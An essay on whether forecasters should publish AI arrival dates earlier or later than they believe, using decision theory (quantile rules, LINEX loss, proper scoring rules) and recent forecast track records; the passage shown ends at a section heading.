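# Whether to Skew AI Timeline Forecasts When One Kind of Error Costs More

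## The argument for publishing an earlier date than one believes

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. The level that matters most for policy is transformative AI, meaning AI capable of changing the world on a civilisational scale. Research groups, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish timelines, and governments, funders and individuals use them to judge how soon they need laws, safeguards or career plans.

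Some people argue that forecasters should deliberately publish an earlier date for AI's arrival than they believe. They think much more harm results when AI arrives before the forecast date and surprises the people who relied on it than when the date passes without AI arriving. Others argue for publishing a later date than forecasters believe, to protect their credibility or to avoid hurrying companies and governments into a race.

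### How widely current forecasts differ

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. By *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), three months later, they had shortened much more. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually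 all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' predictions, was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. These dates are rough, since other readings from that month are about one year later for the weakly general system and two years later for the general one. The Decoder describes weakly general AI as a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, including the mathematics part of an American entrance exam and a complicated old video game. According to Longterm Wiki, a general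 system must also pass a Turing test, handle robotics and score highly on benchmarks of knowledge and programming.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates from an expert panel. The panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), conditional on AGI arriving this century. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms an expert in the top 10 percent in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would count as a miss.

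Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But people also disagree about the same milestone. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far weaker performance on real work than the short forecasts assume. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and judges none of them especially reliable.

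With this much room for honest disagreement, a forecaster could shift a published date by several years and nobody outside would notice.

### Credence, published forecast and planning date

A forecaster's credence is the probability she actually assigns, which for timelines is usually a distribution over arrival dates. Her published forecast is what she tells other people. A planning date is the date by which someone chooses to be ready.

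Suppose a midwife thinks a baby is as likely to come before 10 June as after it. That date is the median of her credence, and she gives it to the parents as her published forecast. The parents choose 15 May as their planning date and pack a hospital bag by then, because packing four weeks early does no harm, while a bag packed a day late is no use. They do not believe the baby will come on 15 May, and the midwife did not have to forecast that date to get them to pack early.

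Now suppose the midwife thinks these parents put things off, so she tells them "27 May" although her own belief has not changed. She has skewed her published forecast, moving it away from her belief because of the effect she expects it to have on the parents. People who argue for leaning early recommend that AI forecasters do the same.

### Four practices that go by the name of leaning early

In the simplest case, a forecaster misstates her distribution. Her median is 2035 but she publishes a median of 2030, and anyone who takes that number at face value is misled about what she thinks.

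Choosing an early summary of an honest distribution is harder to judge. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had published it before the November revision. The most likely year (the mode) was 2028, and the median was 2030. He gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by 2028, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. If a journalist had asked him for "the year," he could have truthfully given either 2028 or 2030 as a summary of the same distribution.

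*AI 2027* followed an earlier timeline than Kokotajlo's median forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. His median then slipped to 2028, but the group kept the earlier year because it was still his mode, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Publishing the mode can be defended on the grounds that any single number leaves out most of a distribution, that the mode is a respectable statistic, and that the full curve was available to anyone who wanted it. But the choice is not neutral. Timeline distributions have a long right tail, because AI can arrive decades late but cannot arrive before today, so the mode normally falls before the median. A forecaster who always reports the mode will therefore nearly always sound earlier than one with the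 same beliefs who reports the median, and few readers know which statistic they are reading. According to Forethought, most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Whether an early summary is a skew depends on the reason for it and on how it is labeled. A forecaster misleads nobody if she says "2028 is my most likely year, though I think it will probably take longer." But if she says only "2028" because 2030 would alarm people less, she has skewed her forecast, even though 2028 is still her most likely year. The AI Futures Project's record shows little sign of a consistent skew. It publishes its distributions, and Kokotajlo's dates moved later after 2023 before they moved earlier again. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the group's dates earlier, reminded readers that the group had promised to revise in both directions.

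A forecaster can also give early scenarios more attention than their probability alone would justify. Defence planners routinely do this. Sarma and colleagues note that a crisis over Taiwan calls for comprehensive plans even if planners think it unlikely, and would treat early AI arrival the same way. This doesn't misstate any probability as long as each scenario is reported with its probability, but the probability is often left out. Many media outlets, for example, reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction.

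Detailed scenarios also tend to give dates that are too early, even when no one intends it. If an author chooses the most likely next event at each step and gives it its most likely duration, the total will be too short. Suppose five stages must happen in sequence, and each most likely takes one year but takes two on average because delays can run long. The step-by-step scenario lasts five years. If the stages are independent and their lengths follow a gamma distribution (a standard curve with a long right tail), the most likely total is nine years, and the chance of finishing within five is about 3 percent.

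Finally, one can plan for an early date without changing the forecast, as the parents did with the hospital bag. Zvi calls a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events will happen after 2027, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case they do. He can hold both views while thinking that arrival in 2027 is less likely than not.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates of an early skew seldom write the argument out. In full it has four stated premises and one that usually goes unspoken.

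1. A too-late forecast costs more than an equally wrong too-early one.
2. An earlier published date makes people prepare more.
3. The credibility that forecasters lose if the date passes is worth less than the preparation gained.
4. No honest method does as well.
5. A forecaster is entitled to do this.

The conclusion is that a forecaster should publish an earlier date than she believes.

The cost premise compares errors of equal size, such as five years late and five years early. It does not concern which error forecasters make more often. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. But a forecaster who accepts that finding should change what she believes, and publishing her corrected belief is not skewing the forecast. The cost premise alone supports planning for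 an early date, not publishing one. I suspect many people who find the argument obvious have accepted the case for early planning and simply assumed that the case for publishing follows. The parents in the example also accept the case for early planning, and they don't need a false date to act on it.

The argument for planning around an earlier date supports publishing one only if publication leads other people to prepare. They have to hear the earlier date, believe it, and do something useful that they would not have done otherwise. Forecasters evidently hope their honest forecasts will have this kind of effect. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues give a date and, within a few paragraphs, call for an industry-wide pause. But the argument for publishing an earlier date also requires that the difference between, say, 2030 and 2033 change what a ministry or a company does.

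The premise about credibility involves a risk that a forecaster can partly calculate from her own distribution. If she held the beliefs Kokotajlo held before November and announced 2028 without qualification, she would think there was a 73% chance of the year ending without the event. She would therefore expect to look wrong, and must think the preparation worth it anyway. Announcing an even earlier date would make this worse, because less of her probability lies before it.

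The fourth premise compares publishing an earlier date with everything else she could do. She could publish the whole distribution, or the date by which she sees a 10 percent chance of arrival. She could describe an early scenario and give its probability, or argue openly that people should prepare sooner than they expect to need to. The midwife could have said "probably 10 June, but pack by the middle of May", and if that would get the bag packed, giving a false date gains nothing.

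If all four premises held, the skew would do more good than the alternatives, and that would be enough for someone who judges acts only by their results. Everyone else also needs the fifth premise. People go to a forecaster to learn what she believes, and they usually decide for themselves what to do. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently. A forecaster who builds her own view of the stakes into the date makes that choice for both of them, and neither can undo it because neither knows how far she moved the date.

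One writer, in a short forum post, accepts much of the argument but rejects its conclusion. The writer thinks precise timelines are close to worthless as predictions, because small errors compound over many steps. The writer also thinks people are hardly penalised for wrong dates, because the public forgets failed predictions and celebrates lucky ones. Erring on the short side therefore seems the more useful mistake, since people who expect AI soon will mostly be better prepared, while those who think they have plenty of time will grow complacent, which could be fatal. But the writer denies that this justifies distorting one's timelines, and asks only that forecasters make sure they are not overestimating how long AI will take and stress that early arrival is a real possibility.

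The post thus accepts the premises about preparation and the unequal harm of errors, and treats lost credibility as a minor harm, but does not endorse skewing the forecast. That leaves checking one's own credence and giving early scenarios more attention, both of which an honest forecaster can do. The post's two empirical claims are also hard to reconcile. If the public forgets dates so easily that a missed forecast does no damage, it is unclear why a published date would lead the same public to change its plans.

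### The mirror argument for leaning late

The same argument supports publishing a later date than one believes if its first three premises are reversed, so that forecasting too early does more harm than forecasting too late. On this view, when the predicted year passes without transformative AI, the public stops trusting the forecaster, and perhaps everyone who shares her concerns, and ignores the next warning, which may be correct. An early date may also cause the wrong kind of preparation. A company that believes its rivals are two years from transformative AI has a reason to cut its safety testing short, and a government with the same belief has a reason to race. Publishing a later date would then protect the forecaster's credibility and make competitors less inclined to rush. It would also reduce preparation somewhat, but on this view that loss matters less.

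Ord, writing for Forethought, raises the part of this worry that concerns credibility. He expects some people to treat *AI 2027* as discredited once 2027 arrives, and he advises against statements that would make a whole community look foolish if AI takes decades. He recommends stating the uncertainty in full, and does not recommend skewing forecasts late. Anyone who recommends a late skew must still show, like someone who argues for an early date, that no honest method would work as well and that forecasters are entitled to misreport what they believe.

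The two arguments also conflict, because a minister who puts off legislation and a company tempted to race will read the same published forecast. A date early enough to get the minister to act may also prompt the company to race.

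## The best single date when errors cost unequal amounts

A planner who must commit to one date can find the best one from the probability she assigns to each possible arrival date of AI and how bad each error would be. A loss function assigns a number to how bad each gap between her chosen date and the actual arrival date would be, such as two years too late or nine years too early. The best date is the one with the lowest average loss, weighted by her probabilities.

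When a date that is too late does more harm than one that is too early, the best single date is usually earlier than the forecaster's median, sometimes by many years. This is standard statistics, but people disagree about whether it should affect what forecasters publish.

### One credence, several best dates

A forecaster might use a lognormal distribution for the wait until transformative AI, which means that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This distribution rules out negative waits and has a long right tail, as timeline forecasts generally do. If her median is 10 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, she puts about two-thirds of her probability between 3.7 and 27 years, and her 80 percent interval runs from about 2.8 to 36 years.

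Her most likely wait, the mode, is 3.7 years. Her mean wait is 16.5 years, because a small chance of a very long wait pulls it up. The mode, the median and the mean are each the best answer under some loss function.

If the loss is the square of the error, the best date is the mean. The average squared error equals the variance of the wait, which the choice of date doesn't affect, plus the squared distance between the chosen date and the mean. That distance is zero only when the chosen date is the mean. The far tail strongly affects the best date because squaring makes one error of 20 years as bad as four errors of 10 years.

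If the loss is the size of the error, the best date is the median. Suppose she has chosen eight years and considers moving the date a month later. The move brings her a month closer to the true date if AI takes longer, and a month further away if AI comes sooner. She thinks AI is more likely to take longer, so she should move the date. She should stop at 10 years, her median, where the two outcomes are equally likely.

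The mode is roughly the best date when all close forecasts are equally good and all misses are equally bad. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the exact version, in which forecasts within a fixed distance of the outcome carry no penalty and all others carry the same penalty. The best forecast is then the middle of the window, extending that distance on each side, that holds the most probability. As the window narrows, its middle approaches the mode.

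Businesses often grade forecasts by percentage error, which is the error divided by the actual outcome. A five-year error counts as 100 percent if the wait was five years but only 10 percent if it was fifty. Gneiting proves that the best forecast under this measure is the median of the distribution obtained by dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome's size. In the lognormal example that median is 3.7 years, so a forecaster graded this way should name a date more than six years before her ordinary median, even if nobody involved thinks that forecasting too late is worse than forecasting too early.

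A simulation in Gneiting's paper shows how misleading an error measure can be when it doesn't match the kind of forecast being made. Gneiting generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process reported the true mean each day, a "pessimist" always said 0.05 and an "optimist" always said 5. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and easily beat her on percentage error. The optimist beat her when Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the actual value. The statistician lost despite knowing far more because these measures don't reward reporting the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median had an average absolute error of 0.86.

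Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observe that surveys tend to ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some respondents may give their mean, and others their median, another quantile or their mode. A journalist who asks an AI researcher for "the year" also leaves it unclear which of these to give.

If errors of equal size cost the same in both directions, and the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, then the mean, median and mode coincide and that common value is the best forecast. The econometrician Clive Granger proved a version of this in 1969. Timeline distributions are so skewed to the right that the choice between mean, median and mode matters even for someone with equal costs.

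### The quantile rule for unequal costs

Now suppose that each year the chosen date falls after AI's arrival costs L (for "late"), and each year it falls before costs a different amount, E (for "early"). Let x be the chosen date and F(x) the probability that AI arrives by then.

Consider moving the date one day later. With probability F(x), AI has already arrived by x, and the move adds a day of lateness. With probability 1 − F(x), AI arrives after x, and the move removes a day of earliness. Moving later therefore pays as long as

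E × (1 − F(x)) > L × F(x).

The planner should keep moving until the two sides are equal. Rearranging the equation gives

F(x) = E / (E + L).

The best date is a quantile, the date by which a given share of the forecaster's probability has accumulated. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the share is one half and the best date is the median. If each year a forecast is too late costs four times as much as each year it is too early, the share is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. For the forecaster with the lognormal distribution, the 20 percent date is 4.3 years away.

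| Cost of a year too late, relative to a year too early | Quantile | Best date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 23.2 years |
| Equal | 50% | 10 years |
| Four times | 20% | 4.3 years |
| Nine times | 10% | 2.8 years |

If each year of being late is four times as bad as a year of being early, planning for the best date, 4.3 years away, gives an average loss equal to 13.8 years of being early. Planning for the median raises the loss to 18.4 years, and planning for the mean raises it to 31.6.

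Planning for the mode, 3.7 years, gives 13.9, which is almost as good as the best date. This is an accident of the distribution's shape, which puts her mode at her 16 percent quantile, the best date for someone for whom being late is 5.3 times as bad as being early. A forecaster who habitually publishes her mode may therefore be giving a date that suits people for whom one error is much worse than the other, without having considered how bad either error is.

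Only the ratio of the costs affects the best date. Doubling both costs doubles the loss but doesn't change the date. The shape of the right tail doesn't affect the date either. If the forecaster decided that her slowest tenth of outcomes would take centuries, her mean would jump, but her 20 percent quantile would stay at 4.3 years. If she thought AI might never arrive, her mean would be infinite, but the day-by-day comparison would still give her a date.

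The best date depends on her uncertainty as well as her costs. If she kept the median of 10 years but halved the standard deviation of the logarithm, the 20 percent quantile would move from 4.3 to 6.6 years. If she knew the arrival date exactly, she would plan for that date however unequal the costs were.

The planner expects this date to pass without AI arriving, since she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will take longer than 4.3 years. That would not make her choice of date a mistake, because she chose to prepare early knowing she would probably not need the preparation so soon.

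### When lateness costs grow exponentially

If harm grows linearly with lateness, the tenth year does no more harm than the first, which there is reason to doubt. A ministry that planned for a date one year too late may be able to improvise, while one that planned for a date ten years too late may have no staff who understand the problem.

A loss function called LINEX, short for "linear-exponential", allows the harm to accelerate. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, credit it to Hal Varian, who introduced it in a 1974 paper on real estate assessment, and to Arnold Zellner's work of 1986. Let d be the chosen date minus the arrival date in years, so that d is positive when the forecast is too late. Apart from a constant that sets the units, the loss is

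exp(a × d) − a × d − 1,

where a is a positive number that sets how fast lateness costs grow. When d is large and positive, the exponential term dominates. When d is large and negative, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the loss grows almost in a straight line.

With a = 0.2, being five years late produces about twice the loss of being five years early. The ratio is nearly four for ten-year errors and about sixteen for twenty-year errors. Small errors produce nearly the same loss in both directions.

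To find the best date, one sets the rate of change of the average loss to zero, which requires the average of exp(a × d) to equal 1. If the wait follows a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, this has a simple solution:

best date = mean − a × variance / 2.

With a mean of 12 years, a standard deviation of 6 and a = 0.2, the variance is 36 and the best date is 12 − 3.6, or 8.4 years. The 3.6-year margin is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the margin.

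The shortcut fails for distributions with a long right tail. The lognormal forecaster has a mean of 16.5 years and a variance of about 467, so with a = 0.2 the formula gives a planning date 30 years in the past. Most of the variance comes from very long waits, but the formula treats it as an equal chance of very short ones. Solving the original condition for her actual distribution gives 7.7 years. That is earlier than her median of 10 but later than the 4.3 years she would choose if each year late were four times as bad as each year early, because LINEX penalizes short delays only lightly. Knowing that lateness is much worse than earliness is therefore not enough to fix a date, because the margin also depends on how the harm grows with the length of the delay.

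The econometricians Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold extended this work in 1997 by examining optimal prediction under asymmetric loss. In 2007, Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann used LINEX in a regime-switching model to derive properties that can be used to test whether forecasts are rational. For readers of forecasts, the main consequence is that a forecaster with unequal costs will miss in the same direction more often than not, even when doing everything right.

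### Asymmetric loss in economic forecasting

Economists had long noticed that professional forecasts err in one direction, and many concluded that the forecasters were irrational. Elliott and colleagues asked whether unequal costs could explain the pattern. They took forecasts of growth in US nominal output from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters and kept the 108 forecasters who had taken part for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them had predicted too little growth on average.

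If a forecaster's loss is the squared error and she uses her information well, her errors should average zero and be unpredictable from what she knew at the time. Close to 30 percent of the forecasters failed this test, when only 5 percent would be expected to fail by chance. The economists then used each forecaster's errors to estimate separate weights for over-prediction and under-prediction, and the failure rate fell to about 5 percent. Most of the estimates implied that forecasters gave predicting too much growth between one and 2.3 times as much weight as predicting too little, a modest asymmetry.

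To guard against using a free weight to excuse every bias, the test estimates the weight from several kinds of information at once, such as past errors and past forecasts. The estimates should agree if the forecaster is rational and has unequal costs, but differ if the forecaster ignores useful information. Elliott and colleagues warn that the test is weak with so few forecasts per person. They also never observed anyone's actual costs, so they showed only that unequal costs could explain the bias.

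A smaller comparison suggests the same thing. In a survey that records where forecasters work, tests rejected the combined hypothesis of rationality and equal costs for none of the six academics, one of the twelve industry economists and six of the fifteen bankers. Academics plausibly have the least to lose from erring in a particular direction, but 33 people are too few to settle the matter.

Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied the same method over successive periods and found that both the degree and the direction of the asymmetry changed, so a reader could not have undone the lean by subtracting a fixed amount.

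Readers of AI timeline forecasts will find it even harder to tell a deliberate lean from poor forecasting. Economists struggled to do so with at least 20 outcomes for each forecaster, and transformative AI will arrive at most once.

### Why one date cannot serve every user

The quantile rule finds the best date for one person with a known loss function, but a published forecast has many readers. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) leaves the decision maker to determine which summary of a distribution she needs, and forecasters usually don't know enough about their readers to choose for them.

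Suppose the lognormal forecaster publishes 4.3 years because she has in mind a safety regulator for whom a year too late is four times as bad as a year too early. An electricity company reads the same forecast. If it builds power stations for AI too soon, they stand idle, so for the company a year too early costs four times as much as a year too late. Its best date is 23.2 years, and planning for 4.3 years instead raises its average loss by 68 percent.

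Publishing the whole distribution avoids this. The regulator can use the 20 percent quantile and the company the 80 percent quantile, and neither has to accept the other's weighting of early and late errors. If the forecaster can publish only a few numbers, the dates by which she sees a 10, 20, 50 and 80 percent chance of arrival would serve most readers. If she publishes a single date that already includes a margin, users may add their own and overcorrect.

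The rule also requires knowing how much worse a late forecast is than an early one. Few people know this, and estimating it is a separate and difficult problem. But a planner who is unsure whether her ratio is four or nine can see from the example that her date moves only from 4.3 to 2.8 years.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards no skew

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. It is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her true credence.

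The Brier score is a simple case. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will arrive by the end of 2030. Her penalty is the square of the gap between the probability she states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if AI arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't. If she says 30 percent, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she instead says 50 percent to prompt more preparation, or 10 percent to calm people down, it rises to 0.25. In general, shifting her stated probability in either direction adds the square of the shift to her expected penalty.

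The same reasoning extends to a distribution over dates. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier penalties for "AI arrives by this date" across every date. A forecaster minimises her expected penalty at each date by reporting her honest probability, so doing this at every date minimises the total. Even if the scorer gives near dates ten times the weight of distant ones because early arrival matters more, she gains nothing by shifting her probabilities.

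Weighting cases by what actually happened rewards skewed forecasts. Gneiting proves that if a scorer weights each case by its outcome, the best forecast comes from a distribution reweighted in the same way. If the public judged forecasters harshly when AI arrived suddenly but barely noticed when a predicted date passed without it, forecasters would do best by overstating the chance of early arrival.

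Giving an early quantile is compatible with a proper score, provided the forecaster labels it as one. Gneiting shows that grading a stated quantile with the matching loss function is itself a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance within 4.3 years, saying so is honest, but giving 4.3 years as the median skews the forecast.

A skew might still do good, because a scoring rule measures only the forecast's accuracy, not what readers do with the forecast. A forecaster who cares more about her readers' preparation than her score may still be tempted to skew it. But she can't defend the skew as better forecasting. The quantile rule doesn't justify it either, because each reader can apply that rule to an honest distribution.

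### Reading dates from Kokotajlo's distribution

One can apply the rule to a real distribution. In an essay for Forethought dated 18 March 2026, Ord reports Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts. The mode is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

The median is the best date for a user to whom both kinds of error cost the same. Since Kokotajlo gave a 27 percent chance of arrival by 2028, that year suits someone for whom each year the date is too late costs about 2.7 times as much as each year it is too early. If the ratio is nine, the best date is 2027, and if it is one ninth, the best date is after 2050. These users could accept all of Kokotajlo's probabilities and still plan for dates more than two decades apart.

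Ord's distribution is broader. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives about a 20 percent chance within five years and a 10 percent chance within three. A user with a cost ratio of nine would therefore plan for about 2029 on Ord's forecast and 2027 on Kokotajlo's. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ, but these planning dates are only two years apart even though the medians are eight years apart, so someone who would suffer badly from an early arrival has less need to decide which forecast is right.

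Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier. On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its median timelines for AI that matches top human experts by about a year and a half, which would move a 2030 median to 2028 or 2029. In August, Lifland and colleagues said timelines had shortened slightly more.

Readers can misread a date that isn't labelled as a most likely year or a median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* more than seven months after publication "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Because they publish their distributions, a reader can check that explanation and recalculate her own planning date after each revision. If they had published only a date that included an undisclosed margin, she could not tell whether a revision reflected new evidence about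 AI or a new opinion about how much preparation people needed.

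## Correcting a known error and adding a deliberate one

A forecaster sometimes has a good reason to move her date that is unrelated to how much harm each kind of error does. If her past forecasts of the same kind mostly gave dates that were too late, her next one is probably too late as well, and she should move it earlier. Unlike a skew, this calibration correction changes what she believes, and her published forecast moves only for that reason.

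A correction and a deliberate error can look the same to outsiders, who see only that a date has moved from 2035 to 2032, for example. The forecaster can tell them apart by asking whether she would make the same change if the opposite error did more harm. Suppose the midwife looks through her records and finds that babies arrive, on average, five days after the date she gave. She starts telling parents 15 June where she would once have said 10 June. This is a correction, because she would make the change whether packing late or packing early did the parents more harm. Telling slow packers "27 May" is a deliberate error, because she would have no reason to give that date to parents who lose money by packing early.

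Eli Lifland made a correction of this sort to the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. The model's date for a superhuman coder, roughly an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, was December 2028. Lifland gave 2030 as his own median because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, he says 2030 now looks more accurate than the model's date. He has again set his dates later than those of the group's new model, but by a smaller margin because the group has tested this one better. Lifland considers early arrival extremely dangerous, so he would probably have moved his dates earlier if he were choosing them for their effect.

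Three months later, the whole group moved its dates sharply earlier in response to new evidence, which suggests that his second correction went in the wrong direction. An honest correction can still be wrong, especially when it is based on the flaws of a single earlier model.

The test also depends on the forecaster being honest with herself. Lifland and his co-authors say they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought. They tried to choose them without looking at the resulting dates, although Lifland had seen the output of a simpler model before setting some of his. Choosing inputs blind is a stronger safeguard than introspection because it keeps the forecaster from adjusting them to reach a particular date.

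One-sided checking is harder to notice. Suppose a model contains two mistakes that cancel out, one adding three years to the forecast and the other subtracting three. A forecaster who fears giving too late a date searches only for assumptions that delay AI. She finds the first mistake, fixes it and publishes a date three years too early, even though the fix was sound. If she had feared giving too early a date, she would have found the other mistake and published a date three years too late. She therefore has to apply the test to her choice of what to check, as well as to each correction.

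### Where forecasters expected too little

Forecasters' errors are easiest to see in forecasts of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, because these forecasts resolve within months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

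This apparent five-year error comes from a small test. A reader commented on the post that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the experts had forecast about two. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

The institute found errors in the same direction in earlier work on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of the best scores in mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13 percent on MATH, and the best system reached about 50. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, but too high for a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

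In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

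People who follow the field full-time have made similar errors. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The next month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

The largest recent surprise was METR's November report on the acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues read the report as implying that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Zvi's *AI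 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Where forecasters expected too much

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February by the AI Futures Project, found that the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, was too fast for 2025. For each measurable prediction, the group estimated how fast the world had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The average across categories was about 65 percent. The average across the 15 individual predictions was 75 percent, but seven of those concerned computing power, and the group did not want one topic to dominate.

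One of the scenario's worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The authors had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months behind the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Progress on time horizons was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with the model's actual curve or an erroneous graph the group had published.

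Part of the low grade reflects a change in the starting point. The scenario did especially badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, with a pace of only 17 percent. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up, and less because growth since then had been slow.

In August the group revised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used about 75. By then it had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. In November it estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. So the scenario was too fast for 2025, but by late 2026 it was too slow on the measure its authors now think matters most. The 65 percent figure also doesn't mean that the authors' beliefs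 were too early by that much, because the scenario ran faster than their medians.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that other forecasters also expected too much of 2025, but argues that as a group they shouldn't change their views much because of it. Respondents to one survey for that year predicted 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score was 81 percent. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Shifting both forecasts in the same direction, earlier or later, would have improved one and worsened the other.

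Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin claimed that his company would have AGI by the end of that year and offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's prediction as mostly false and Taelin's as false. These are memorable claims by confident people, so they don't show how far off the typical forecaster was.

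Metaculus's median for "weakly general" AI has also moved later. It was about January 2027 in mid-2025, and over the following year it slipped by between eight and 20 months, depending on the reading. Sarma and colleagues report the opposite trend over a longer period, with Metaculus-style estimates for both weak and strong versions of AGI falling from about 50 years away to about five.

A forecast date can slip even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving every month, and the median wait is two years. If a year passes without AI, the median wait is still two years, so the median date has moved a year later. A well-calibrated forecaster's date will slip every month until AI arrives, then jump earlier. This effect would produce at least as much slip as the smaller estimates for Metaculus.

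Older predictions of human-level AI have a worse record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions going back to 1950 and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed.

### Why benchmark errors don't fix an arrival date

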